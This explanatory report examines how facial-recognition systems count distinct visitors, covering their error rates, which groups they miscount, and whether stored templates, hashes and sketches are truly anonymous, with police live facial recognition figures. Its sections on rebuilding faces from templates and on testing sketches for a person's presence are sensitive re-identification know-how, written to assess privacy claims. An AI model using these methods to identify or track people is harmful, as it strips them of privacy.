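A count over days or weeks depends on recognising faces, and NIST has the most extensive data on how well software does this. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images that it keeps secret. In a one-to-many test, the software searches a gallery of stored templates for each new face. A false positive is a match for someone who isn't in the gallery, and a live counter that made this mistake would fail to count a new visitor. A false negative is a failure to match someone who is in the gallery, which would make the counter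 count a returning visitor again.

The best algorithms now make few errors on good photographs, even in very large galleries. The developer IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported that it ranked first in most scenarios in NIST's latest one-to-many test, including a search among 12 million people. It also said its errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

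Older software can be much worse. In *Face Recognition*, Patrick Grother (2026), who works on these tests at NIST, gave the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, so a counter using either one would have recorded two people. An algorithm from 2024 and another from 2025 matched them strongly.

NIST also tests face recognition on video of people who aren't posing for the camera, such as people walking past. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compared the best algorithms from 2015 and 2024 on the same footage. The miss rate is the share of people in the gallery whom the software failed to find.

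| Scene | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-boarding gate | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 35% | 5% |
| Television and news footage | 62% | 20% |

These are large improvements, but counting distinct people is harder than NIST's test in two ways. NIST usually fills its galleries with still photographs, whereas a shop has only what its own cameras recorded on earlier visits. NIST also gives credit if the software recognises a person at any point in a clip. Hom and colleagues give the example of a woman whom the software loses and finds again, so one clip produces three separate tracks. Only one matches her stored picture. NIST scores this as a success, but a counter that handled each track separately would add two people to the total.

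### Light, angle and distance

Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the conditions in which face recognition should work. The strictest envelope requires good light, adequate resolution, an uncovered face, and a head turned or tipped up or down by no more than 5 degrees and tilted sideways by no more than 8. Modern software often works far outside these limits. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people, and algorithms ranked it first when they searched with a 2014 photo of him in full profile.

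Poor images can push the count in either direction. Underexposure makes two pictures of one person look less alike, which raises the count. Very low resolution can lower it, because tiny, blurry faces may get high similarity scores with strangers. Grother shows this with a face of 32 by 24 pixels. Turning the head away increases both errors, so a camera high above a door can count some visitors more than once and count others together as one person.

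The distance at which face recognition works depends heavily on the lens. Hom and colleagues found that recognition was possible at 300 metres even through turbulent air, but that accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond. The recordings used long lenses and cooperative subjects, so they are of little use for predicting how well a wide-angle shop camera would recognise a face in the background.

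Counts from photo archives are less reliable when the photos span many years, particularly for children. In one test, an algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys who had been photographed as young teenagers when it searched with a picture taken ten years later. Software could therefore count one child in a family photo library as several people. It could also count identical twins as one person, since most software can't reliably tell them apart. About 0.7% of people in the United States have an identical twin.

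Critics say NIST tests on photographs that are too good to represent real deployments. NIST agrees that poor pictures cause more misses and that its images don't include every possible defect. But it points out that false match rates vary widely between groups of people even in good portraits, so better cameras alone won't remove those differences.

### Whom the software miscounts

False match rates differ far more between groups than false non-match rates do. NIST generally finds more false matches among women, people born in Africa and Asia, the old, and the very young, though some algorithms are exceptions. It uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity because it doesn't have detailed ethnicity data for its photographs.

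The size of the gap depends on the algorithm. With one, searches for East Asian women gave about 200 times as many false positives as searches for Eastern European women. With another, no group had more than three times the rate of Eastern European women. The first gap is partly due to the gallery, which held more than three times as many East Asian women and so created more chances for a false match. NIST also estimated false match rates that allow for group size. By these estimates, West African women had about 60 times the rate of Eastern European women with one algorithm and about 4 times with another.

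A single average error rate can conceal differences between demographic groups. NIST set the threshold of one algorithm to give a nominal false match rate of about 1 in 33,000. At that threshold, the algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of photographs of different Polish men aged 20 to 35, and about 1 in 72 pairs of different Nigerian women over 65.

NIST uses an invented example to show how such rates affect a search. A gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between two women, 1 in 10 million between two men, and zero between a woman and a man. The chance that a new face matches somebody in the gallery is then:

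- for a woman, 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2
- for a man, 80,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.008

If 1,000 new women and 1,000 new men arrive, the software wrongly matches about 200 of the women and 8 of the men to people it has already counted, so it would add about 800 women and 992 men. A council that used such counts to compare two neighbourhoods could wrongly conclude that one had fewer visitors, because the software had mistaken more of its visitors for people already counted.

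NIST recommends setting the threshold based on the group with the most false matches. In a counting system, this helps avoid counting different people in that group as one person, but more people in every other group are counted more than once.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes many false non-matches to poor photography, such as underexposure of dark skin, overexposure of fair skin, or a camera at the wrong height for very tall or short people. An operator can fix much of this with better lighting and camera placement.

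### "Faces scanned" is not a number of people

Operators often publish the number of faces their cameras have scanned. This figure usually counts every passage separately, so it can be many times the number of people. If a camera at a station entrance scans 100,000 faces from Monday to Friday, it may have seen 10,000 commuters who each passed twice a day, or 100,000 people who each passed once. The figure also goes up when the software loses track of a face and detects it again, and it leaves out anyone whose face the software never detected.

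The error rate also depends on whether it is calculated per face scanned or per distinct person. If the system raises ten false alerts in the commuters' case, each for a different person, the rate is one per 10,000 faces scanned but one per 1,000 people. Police forces also publish totals of this kind, so a reader needs to know which denominator they used.

Even experts can't determine the number of people from the number of faces alone. One NIST photo gallery has more than twice as many images as people, with 727,975 images of 349,746 people. NIST could not calculate a false positive rate for its 2015 video test because it did not know how many people were in the footage. For the 2024 test, it used videos with a known number of people.

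### What to ask an operator for

An operator who publishes a distinct count should be able to provide most of the following.

- A hand-counted sample from the same cameras, at both busy and quiet times. The people counting shouldn't see the software's answer first. *HAJJv2-CrowdCount* (2026), a set of hand-counted videos of pilgrims, distinguishes independent counting from a quicker method in which annotators start with the software's detections and add the people it missed. The quicker method can carry over the software's false detections.
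- A test with volunteers who come back. If 50 people each visit ten times over a month, the software should put them into 50 groups, and any extra groups show how often it splits people. This test can't say much about false matches, because 50 people make only 1,225 pairs. For those, NIST suggests running the system offline on a large batch of searches.
- The threshold, together with the two error rates measured at that threshold and the number of templates in the test. A score by itself means little, since some developers use a scale from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. The scale can also change between software versions, so an update may shift the count when the number of visitors hasn't changed.
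- The total at a slightly stricter and a slightly laxer threshold. If the count moves from 9,000 to 14,000, the operator should publish a range.
- Both error rates by sex, age and ethnicity or skin colour, for groups that resemble the people who actually pass the camera.
- The direction of past errors. A system that always counts 10% too few can still show whether visitor numbers are rising, but one that is 10% too high in winter and 10% too low in summer can't.

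## Whether the stored data are anonymous

Operators of counting systems often describe their data as anonymous, as Cadillac Fairview did with its "Anonymous Video Analytics". They usually give one or more of four reasons: the system holds no names, it deletes the images, it hashes the identifiers, or it keeps only totals. The same practical test applies to all four. Suppose someone with access to the stored data also has a photograph of Ana or her phone's network address. If they can find out whether she came to the shop last Tuesday, the data are not anonymous. Regulators apply their own legal tests to the same technical facts.

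### No names

A database of templates filed under serial numbers fails this test. Anyone with access to the database and the recognition model can search the database with a photograph of Ana, perhaps from social media or a staff pass, and find the file that lists her visits.

Templates also contain personal information that can be extracted without a search. *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, 2026) cites work that extracted sex, race, age and hair colour from templates.

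### No images

Deleting the photographs protects people less than it seems to, because software can rebuild a recognisable face from a template. Recent attacks work roughly like this:

1. The attacker runs public photographs through the recognition model to get pairs of photographs and templates.
2. They train a network to translate each template into the input of an image generator that already produces realistic faces.
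3. They adjust the network until the generated faces closely resemble the originals and give similar templates.
4. They enter a stolen template, and the generator produces a face.

The attacker must be able to submit photographs to the model, but doesn't need to know its internal settings. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GMoE-FTI*, trained one system to rebuild faces from the templates of five recognition models and tested it on a standard collection of 13,233 photographs. They used recognition software to compare each rebuilt face with the original photograph and with other photographs of the same person. The threshold for a match was loose enough to accept 1% of pairs of strangers.

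| Model that produced the template | Matches the original photograph | Matches another photograph of the person |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.7% | 75.9% |
| ArcFace | 99.8% | 76.1% |
| MagFace | 92.5% | 61.3% |
| AdaFace (not used in training) | 47.3% | 21.2% |

The last column better indicates the risk of identification, because someone trying to identify a rebuilt face would have to compare it with another picture. FaceNet is the model used in the Canadian mall directories.

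The result for AdaFace greatly weakens an argument operators could once have made, that stolen templates were of little use to a thief who didn't know which model had produced them. Four earlier methods, trained only on ArcFace templates, rebuilt faces from those templates very well but scored about 1% on AdaFace templates, which is what chance alone would give at this threshold.

Rebuilt faces can also fool recognition systems other than the one that made the template. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, rebuilt faces from the templates of 1,000 high-quality photographs. When one common model made the templates, four other recognition systems accepted an average of 84% of the rebuilt faces as the right person, with rates from 66% to 99%. The test used the same loose threshold, so fewer would pass a strict border check.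 On 500 low-resolution photographs, closer to what a shop camera records, the average was 63%. Splitting each template between two servers gives only partial protection, because the method could still rebuild the general structure of a face from half of its numbers.

An operator who wants to find Ana does not need reconstruction, since searching with her photograph is easier. Reconstruction is more useful to a thief who has templates but does not know whose they are.

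### Hashed identifiers

A hash function turns an input of any length into a code of fixed length. The same input always gives the same code, while even a slightly different input gives an unrelated one. There is no practical way to calculate the input from the code.

This works well for counting exact identifiers. Some systems count phones instead of faces, using the network address that each device broadcasts. If a phone uses the same address on every visit, its hash is also the same, so the software can count distinct hashes and discard the addresses.

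The codes are still not anonymous, because anyone who knows the address of Ana's phone can hash it and look for the result. An attacker who doesn't know the address can try every possible one. A standard network address has 48 binary digits, so there are about 281 trillion possibilities. A machine that computes 10 billion hashes a second could hash them all in under eight hours.

Operators can prevent this by mixing in a secret value, called a salt, before hashing. Only someone who holds the salt can then compute the codes. If the operator destroys the salt every night and uses a new one in the morning, nobody can link Monday's codes to Tuesday's, but the system can no longer count distinct visitors over a week.

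Ordinary hashing does not work on faces. Two photographs of Ana give slightly different templates and therefore unrelated hashes, so the system would count her as a new person every time. Rounding the template's numbers before hashing doesn't solve this. Suppose a template has 128 numbers, and each independently has a 5% chance of rounding differently in the second photograph. The chance that all 128 stay the same is 0.95¹²⁸, or about 1 in 700.

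A supplier who claims to hash faces is therefore probably doing something else. The software may match templates in the usual way and then hash the visitor's serial number, in which case the templates still exist. Or it may use a transformation that gives similar faces similar outputs.

### Protected and encrypted templates

Such transformations belong to a field called template protection. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) lists the field's three main requirements. Irreversibility means nobody can feasibly recover the original template from the protected one. Unlinkability means nobody can match one person's protected templates across different systems. Renewability means an operator can replace a stolen template with a new one, as one would replace a stolen password.

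PolyProtect, a method designed for faces, replaces each group of five numbers v₁ to v₅ in a template with a single number:

p = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + c₃v₃^e₃ + c₄v₄^e₄ + c₅v₅^e₅

The coefficients c are different nonzero whole numbers between −50 and 50, and the exponents e are the numbers 1 to 5 in any order. Together they form a key, and normally each person has their own. This works for a phone that checks its owner's face, because it can always use the owner's key, but a counter can't select a visitor's key without first identifying them. If it gave Ana a new key on each visit, it couldn't link her protected templates and would count her as a new person each time.

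Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues ran into this problem while working on a humanitarian aid system that has to detect people who register twice. Their solution is to use one key for everyone. They found three ways of choosing a shared key so that their best attack could not recover the original templates. They did not test how accurately a system could then find duplicates.

Even if nobody can reverse these templates, they are not anonymous, because anyone with the shared key can transform a new photograph of Ana in the same way and search for her. Any system that can recognise her when she returns can be used this way.

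Claims of irreversibility also depend on which attacks researchers have tried. In *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* (2026), the same group showed that changing the attack's measure of distance made PolyProtect templates easier to invert than in earlier tests. They now test each random key by attacking a template made with it and discard the key if the attack succeeds.

Han, Li and Denzler also tried to rebuild faces from protected templates. With PolyProtect and a separate key for each person, their best network fooled the four recognition systems between 6% and 50% of the time. With another method, MLP-Hash, and one random setting shared by everyone, it succeeded between 55% and 82% of the time. The two methods differ in other ways, so the shared setting may explain only part of the gap. But a counter needs a shared setting, so an operator shouldn't rely on test results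 for separate keys.

Encryption protects templates more strongly against theft. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In Kim, Paik and colleagues' *IDFace* (2025), one server holds the encrypted templates and a second holds the secret key. When a new face arrives, the first server computes its similarity to every stored template in encrypted form. The second server decrypts the scores and reports the best match if its score is above the threshold. The system searched a million templates in 126 milliseconds, about twice as long as an unprotected search, and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on standard tests.

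The stored data are well protected against a thief who copies the first server's database, because the thief can't read any of it. But they aren't anonymous to an operator who controls both servers. That operator can still search for Ana, because the system is designed to answer such searches.

### Only totals

A total alone usually reveals very little. If a shop reports 1,204 different visitors in March and has deleted everything else, nobody can normally tell from that number whether Ana was one of them. But adding daily totals to get a monthly one would count repeat visitors more than once, so many data systems store a sketch for each day, a compact summary that can be merged with others to estimate the number of distinct items.

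HyperLogLog is the most widely used sketch. It contains a row of counters that all start at zero, and it adds each identifier in four steps:

1. Hash the identifier into a string of zeros and ones.
2. Use the first p digits to choose one of 2^p counters.
3. Find the position of the first 1 among the remaining digits.
4. If this position is higher than the counter's current value, raise the counter to it. Otherwise change nothing.

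Suppose p is 2 and the hash is 10001101. The first two digits, 10, are the number 2 in binary, so they select counter 2. In the remaining digits, 001101, the first 1 is in third place, so counter 2 rises to 3 unless it is already 3 or higher.

The counters give an estimate because long runs of zeros are rare. Half of all random strings start with 1, a quarter with 01 and an eighth with 001, so a counter at 3 suggests that roughly eight different people were assigned to it. A formula combines all the counters into a total. A returning visitor has the same hash and doesn't change the counters. To merge the counts from two days, the software keeps the higher value of each pair of counters. With p at 15, the default for Google's production systems, the 32,768 counters take up about 25 kilobytes and give a typical error of 0.6%.

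A face-counting system can't feed templates directly into a sketch, because a sketch needs identifiers that match exactly. The system first has to assign each face a serial number by comparing it with stored templates. So although a sketch can replace the list of identifiers when counting phones, an operator counting faces still has to keep the templates for the whole counting period.

### Finding someone in a sketch

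A sketch can be used to find out whether a particular person was there, even though it contains no list of people. *Cardinality Estimators do not Preserve Privacy* (Desfontaines, Lochbihler and Basin, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of an employee of a location service who wants to know whether her partner visited a certain restaurant or saw a doctor. She copies the sketch for that place and day, adds her partner's identifier, and checks whether any counter changes.

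In a simple example, the sketch has four counters, numbered 0 to 3, and only Ana and Ben visited. Ana's hash raised counter 2 to a value of 3, and Ben's raised counter 1 to a value of 1.

| Person tested | Hash | Counter and value | Does the sketch change? | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10001101 | Counter 2, value 3 | No | She may have been there |
| Chloe | 10010010 | Counter 2, value 2 | No | She may have been there |
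| Dev | 11010110 | Counter 3, value 2 | Yes | He was certainly not there |

Chloe was absent, but adding her leaves the sketch unchanged because Ana had already raised the same counter higher than Chloe would. Such coincidences are common with four counters but rare with thousands of counters and only 1,000 visitors. In that case, an unchanged sketch is strong evidence that the person was there.

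Bayes' rule shows how strong. Let s be the attacker's suspicion before looking, and q the chance that an absent person would leave the sketch unchanged. A person who was there always leaves it unchanged, so the suspicion afterwards is:

s / (s + (1 − s) × q)

If q is 0.0225, a suspicion of 1% becomes 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0225), or about 31%.

| Suspicion before | Suspicion after |
|---|---|
| 1% | 31% |
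| 10% | 83% |
| 50% | 98% |

Desfontaines and colleagues give these percentages, which imply the value of q, for the 500 most exposed people in a sketch of 1,000. These people are more exposed because their hashes have longer runs of zeros, so someone else is less likely to have raised the same counter as high.

The researchers also simulated the attack with Google's default setting and 10,000 random targets. Adding any one target left at most 5.5% of the sketches of 1,000 other people unchanged. At 5.5%, an unchanged sketch raises a 1% suspicion that the target is already in it to about 15%, and a 10% suspicion to about 66%. The risk falls as more people are added to the sketch, but for an average person it becomes reasonable only above about 10,000 people. A sketch for one shop entrance on one day would often contain far fewer.

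### Why a better sketch can't solve this

Desfontaines and colleagues also proved that this problem extends beyond HyperLogLog. No method can both stay accurate and hide who is in the sketch if it ignores repeats, gives the same result whatever order people arrive in, and can merge any number of sketches without losing accuracy. Desfontaines summarised the result in a blog post about the paper, *Research post*.

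The proof starts from a weak definition of privacy, because if that is impossible to meet, so is any stronger one. The definition assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the other people in the sketch, and it requires privacy only once the sketch contains at least N people. Looking at the sketch must not multiply the odds that a given person is in it by more than e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. Learning that someone was absent doesn't count as a privacy failure.

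The argument has three steps. First, to hide who is in the sketch, a large share of absent people must leave it unchanged when someone adds them. Otherwise the employee's test would work. Second, this share grows with the count. A sketch of 5,000 people is equivalent to ten merged sketches of 500, and a newcomer changes it only if they would have changed every one of the ten. Third, the sketch must then estimate the total from the few newcomers who do change it, as a pollster would from a tiny sample. For a count of n people, the variance, which is the square of the typical error, is at least:

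(1 − c^k) / c^k × (n − kN), where c = 1 − e^(−ε)

Here k can be any whole number up to n/N, and the limit is the largest result that any such k gives. Suppose the odds may at most double, so c is ½, and privacy must hold for 500 or more people.

| True count | Smallest possible typical error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 people (2%) |
| 5,000 | 505 people (10%) |
| 10,000 | 16,191 people (162%) |

A sketch of 1,000 people could in principle be both private and useful, but by 10,000 the estimate from a private sketch is worthless. The researchers proved the same limit for methods that use random noise. The theorem does not apply if accuracy is allowed to get worse with each merge, so an operator who only needs to combine a few sketches may have other options.

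### When a sketch can be private

Dickens, Thaler and Ting's later paper, *Order-Invariant Cardinality Estimators Are Differentially Private* (2022), proved that nearly all common sketches, including HyperLogLog, can meet a stricter standard of privacy under certain conditions. This seems to contradict the earlier conclusion.

That standard is differential privacy. An algorithm meets it if its output is almost equally likely whether or not the data include any one person. For every person and every set of possible outputs:

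chance with the person ≤ e^ε × chance without the person + δ

The same must hold with the two chances swapped. The small number δ allows for rare failures and is zero in the strictest version. If ε is 0.69, e^ε is about 2, so the odds can at most double, which would raise a suspicion of 10% to about 18%.

The proof relies on the following conditions.

- The hash function is secret. An attacker who can't compute Ana's hash doesn't know which counter to look at.
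- The sketch contains enough people. The minimum is k / (1 − e^(−ε)), where k is the largest number of people whose removal could change the sketch. In HyperLogLog this is at most one person per counter. With ε at 0.69, a sketch with 512 counters needs more than 1,024 people, and one with 32,768 counters needs more than 65,536.
- The software ignores some people at random, which is called down-sampling. It uses a second secret hash to select a fixed share of people and scales the estimate up afterwards. With ε at 0.69, it ignores half.

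If there may be too few visitors, the software can add invented ones at the start and subtract them from the estimate. This makes small counts less accurate. Without down-sampling, large sketches still meet the version of the standard that allows rare failures, and δ shrinks exponentially as the count grows.

The two results are compatible because they assume different attackers. Desfontaines and colleagues consider an insider who has the sketch and knows the hash function, while Dickens and colleagues consider someone who doesn't know the function. Dickens and colleagues' 2022 paper states that the earlier theorem applies only when an attacker can create and merge any number of sketches. An earlier version of the paper, *(Nearly) All Cardinality Estimators Are Differentially Private*, states that the theorem applies only when the attacker knows the hash function and nobody has added noise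 that the attacker doesn't know. The hash-function condition is more useful, since the employee's test requires only one sketch and a way to compute her partner's hash. The exclusion of unknown noise is too broad, because the theorem also covers noisy methods as long as merging doesn't make them less accurate.

A secret hash also has weaknesses. Sketches can be merged only if they all use the same secret, so an operator who wants monthly counts has to keep the secret for at least a month. Desfontaines and colleagues also describe an attack that works without the secret. Someone who knows from social media that Ana was at five places can compare the sketches from those places, work out part of her hash from what they have in common, and then test other sketches for her. Dickens and colleagues prove their guarantee for one sketch, but a shopping centre with four entrances would produce 120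 daily sketches in a month.

### Publishing counts over time

A published total is much easier to protect than a stored sketch. Adding or removing one person changes an exact distinct count by at most one, so random noise of one or two people is enough for differential privacy with ε = 0.69. Counts made by face software need more noise, because its errors can let one person's photographs change the count by more than one.

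Protecting privacy reduces accuracy more when a count is published repeatedly, because each new figure reveals a little more about who has come or gone. *Private Counting of Distinct Elements in the Turnstile Model and Extensions* (Henzinger, Sricharan and Steiner, 2024) studies counts that an operator updates continuously as people enter and leave the data, such as the number of different people seen in the last 30 days. Ana enters this count on her first visit and leaves it after 30 days without another visit.

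The error depends on the total number of times people enter or leave the count. Under the strictest form of differential privacy, where δ is zero, the error grows roughly with the square root of that number, so ten times as many changes make it about three times as large. If δ can be above zero, the error grows roughly with the cube root, and the same tenfold increase about doubles it. Provably, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

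These results are for item-level privacy, which hides everything one person did. Event-level privacy is weaker and hides only a single arrival or departure. An operator who offers only event-level privacy could hide that Ana came on Tuesday but still reveal that she is a regular, so anyone who claims to protect privacy should specify which kind they mean.

Even the stronger kind protects only the published figures. Henzinger and colleagues' algorithm stores the true count for every individual while it runs, so anyone who can read its memory can see who is included.

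### Which designs support a claim of anonymity

The answer depends on what the operator keeps and who has access to it.

| What the operator keeps | Who could find out whether Ana came | Is it anonymous? |
|---|---|---|
| Templates with serial numbers, but no photographs | Anyone with the database, the recognition model and a picture of her | No |
| Protected templates with one shared key | Anyone who also has the key | No |
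| Encrypted templates | Anyone who controls both the database and the secret key | No, but well protected against theft |
| Hashed phone addresses | Anyone who knows her address and the salt, if there is one | No |
| A sketch with a known hash function | Anyone with the sketch and her identifier, though not with certainty | No |
| One sketch with a secret hash, enough people and down-sampling | Mainly people who know the secret | To outsiders, if every condition holds |
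| An exact total, with everything else deleted | Only someone who already knows who else was counted | Usually |
| A total with enough random noise, with everything else deleted | Nobody, beyond a small and known change in the odds | Yes |

When a system counts distinct faces, the last two rows describe its data only after the count has finished. To count March's distinct visitors, the system has to keep searchable templates of their faces until the end of the month. The operator can therefore truthfully say that the published total is anonymous, but not that the system is.

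## What else the same data can be used for

A stored face template is much more useful if the system also records which camera captured the face and when. The Canadian mall directories sent the template, camera and time to a server for every sighting. A system that counts a month's distinct visitors also stores a serial number for each visitor.

### One database, many questions

Suppose a shopping centre has cameras at its north door, in its pharmacy and in its food court, and its database for one week holds nine sightings. Each row of the database also contains a face template, which the table leaves out.

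| Visitor number | Camera | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20,417 | North door | Monday 12:02 |
| 20,418 | North door | Monday 12:02 |
| 20,417 | Pharmacy | Monday 12:10 |
| 20,417 | Food court | Monday 12:25 |
| 20,418 | Food court | Monday 12:26 |
| 20,417 | North door | Thursday 12:05 |
| 20,418 | North door | Thursday 12:05 |
| 20,417 | Pharmacy | Thursday 12:11 |
| 31,002 | North door | Thursday 12:40 |

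The first column contains three different numbers, so the distinct count is 3. The same rows can answer several other questions.

| Question | What the software does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often does 20,417 come? | Counts the days on which the number appears | Twice this week |
| Where did 20,417 go on Monday? | Sorts that number's rows by time | From the door to the pharmacy, then to the food court |
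| Who was with 20,417? | Looks for numbers that keep appearing at the same camera within a minute | Probably 20,418 |
| Are the police looking for any of these people? | Compares the templates with those of wanted people | Depends on the list |
| Who is 20,417? | Compares the templates with a photograph that has a name | Ana, if the photograph is hers |

Arriving together once is weak evidence that two people know each other. If 5,000 people come through the north door over ten hours, about eight enter in an average minute. But strangers rarely share a minute twice. If the same 5,000 people came on both days, each at random times, the expected number of strangers who entered in the same minute as Ana on both days would be:

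5,000 × 1/600 × 1/600 ≈ 0.014

The 600 is the number of minutes in ten hours. Real visitors arrive less randomly than this. Two strangers who take the same train to work may walk in at the same time every morning, and the software would list them as companions.

Someone with the photograph from Ana's staff pass could put her name on all five of her rows, but a shop's payment records might identify her without a photograph. If only one bank card was used at the pharmacy just after both of 20,417's visits, the card's owner is probably 20,417.

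An operator who wants only a monthly total could delete the record of the camera and time after filing each sighting. Nobody could then reconstruct Ana's visits, route or companions from the database, but someone with her photograph could still find out that she came that month.

An operator could do all of this, but there is much less evidence that commercial operators have. The investigators of the Canadian malls, for example, found no sign that anyone had identified a shopper. Most of the documented uses are by police forces, because they publish more about their face recognition.

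### Looking for people on a watchlist

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a set of templates of people the police are looking for. When a passer-by's template is similar enough to one on the watchlist, the software alerts an officer, who compares the pictures and decides whether to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police first tested the technology at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and has used it operationally since 2020, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*.

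The Metropolitan Police publishes a log of every deployment, meaning one session at one location. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 240 deployments from January to August 2026, with about 4.0 million faces, 2,372 alerts and 1,230 arrests in total. The force made fewer arrests in the whole year to September 2025, for which Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, reported 203 deployments, 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) put the force's total at over 1,400 arrests, so the total was above 2,600 by the end of August 2026.

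Most deployments use a van that carries the cameras and computers. For a pilot in Croydon, south London, the police instead fixed cameras to lampposts and similar structures at both ends of the high street, and switched them on only when officers were present. The force announced the results in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026). Over 24 operations between October 2025 and March 2026, the cameras recorded more than 470,000 passers-by and led to 173 arrests, about one per 2,700 passers-by. Those arrested included people wanted for kidnap and rape, and 37 arrests were for breaching court-imposed conditions.

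The deployment log supports these figures. It lists 12 operations on Croydon's North End from January to March, with about 262,000 faces and 89 arrests, roughly half the pilot's totals. The force also reported that crime in the area fell 10.5% from the same period a year earlier. This drop is weaker evidence for the cameras because the force didn't compare the area with similar streets without them.

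In June 2026, two months after a court upheld its policy, the Metropolitan Police announced that it would bring fixed cameras to the West End and Soho by the end of the year. News reports in October described the cameras due on Oxford Street in December as permanent, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) in Crow's Nest, a daily digest of surveillance news. The force's announcement, *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (2026), says that the cameras will not be permanent in any one location and that officers can move them as crime patterns change.

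Facial recognition may lead to fewer arrests per face scanned in the West End than it did in Croydon. In the borough of Westminster, which includes most of the West End, 34 deployments in 2025 scanned over a million faces and led to 147 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*.

Smaller forces use the technology too. McMillan (2026) reported in *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* that Cambridgeshire Police scanned 56,534 faces in two six-hour operations in Peterborough in May and June 2026. The scans produced ten alerts, nine of which officers confirmed as matches, and led to four arrests or other disposals.

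| Place and period | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | Over 470,000 | 173 | About 2,700 |
| All of London, January to August 2026 | About 4.0 million | 1,230 | About 3,250 |
| Westminster, 2025 | Over 1 million | 147 | About 6,800 |
| Oxford Circus, three deployments in 2026 | 130,749 | 10 | About 13,100 |
| Peterborough, two operations in 2026 | 56,534 | 4, including other disposals | About 14,100 |

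Part of the difference probably comes from the watchlists. Peterborough's listed 579 and 577 people, while London's listed between about 14,900 and 18,800. A force can lengthen its watchlist without changing anything on the street, so people walking past the same camera may be compared with many more faces from one month to the next.

A face recognition system can scan many faces without finding anyone it is looking for. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London stations, with no correct alerts and one false one, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. The figures don't show whether wanted people stayed away from the stations or walked past without setting off an alert.

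Police in Western Australia reported about 900,000 scans in the first three months of a trial with equipment from the Japanese company NEC. They credited the trial with a "tangible increase in community safety" (McConvey, 2026, *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans*). The number of scans measures how heavily police used the cameras, so it can't by itself show that safety improved.

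### What happens to faces that match nothing

Almost no one who passes these cameras is on a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police says it deletes the data of people who cause no alert, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reported that in Croydon the force deleted facial images when the software found no match. The force creates a new watchlist for each deployment, no more than 24 hours in advance, and deletes it immediately afterwards. McMillan reported that Cambridgeshire Police automatically deletes faces that cause no alert, and deletes images linked to an alert immediately after use or within 24 hours.

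Deleting face templates immediately prevents police from searching them later. Suppose Ana passes a police camera on Monday and police add her to a watchlist on Wednesday. Police can search for her past visits if the system kept her template, but otherwise it can only find her if she passes again.

Deleting templates achieves little if the operator keeps the video, because software can compute new templates from it at any time.

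| What the operator keeps | Can police find Monday's visit on Wednesday? | Can software count distinct people? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither templates nor video | No | No |
| Video for a month, but no templates | Yes, after computing templates from the video | Yes, in the same way |
| Templates for a month | Yes, with a quick search | Yes |

A watchlist system compares each passer-by with the people on the list but not with other passers-by. It can't count distinct people because it can't recognise repeat appearances by someone who isn't on the list. The London log accordingly has a column for "Faces seen (estimate)" but none for people. Its total of about 490,000 faces for 25 deployments on Croydon's North End from January to August 2026 can therefore include the same shopper many times.

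Both the police and their critics sometimes treat the number of faces scanned as the number of distinct people. When the force announced the Croydon results, it described more than 470,000 "people" walking past the camera. South East Londoner divided the arrests for 2025 by the number of faces and reported three arrests per 10,000 people scanned.

To turn a watchlist system into a distinct count, an operator would have to make the software keep the template of each face that matches nothing, give it a serial number, and compare every later face with the stored templates as well as the watchlist. Turning a distinct count into a watchlist system is easier, since the software already computes a template of every face and compares it with a stored set. The operator only has to add the templates of wanted people and an alert. Neither change necessarily requires new cameras, and people walking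 past would see no difference.

### Searching recordings after the event

Retrospective facial recognition means searching recorded video or stored photographs for a face after the event. The Metropolitan Police uses it on pictures and short videos of unidentified people, typically from security cameras, mobile phones or members of the public. Software compares each face with some of the force's custody images, which are photographs of people it has arrested, and a person reviews any match.

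The procedure, as the force describes it, closely resembles the commercial systems. First the software computes a template for every picture in the reference library. An officer then submits a picture of the unknown person, chooses the right face if there are several, and the search begins.

This kind of search starts with an unknown face and looks for a name. To find out where a known person has been, police would instead compare that person's photograph with the faces in recorded footage. With ordinary video, software first has to detect all the faces and compute their templates. A database built to count distinct people makes the search much easier because it already contains the templates, grouped by person and, in many systems, labeled with a place and time.

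In October 2026, French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, according to Crow's Nest's one-line summary of a report in the trade publication Biometric Update. The figure reflects how much footage police could draw on, not how many people they searched for or identified. The case shows that cameras that record people for other reasons can make them part of a face search.

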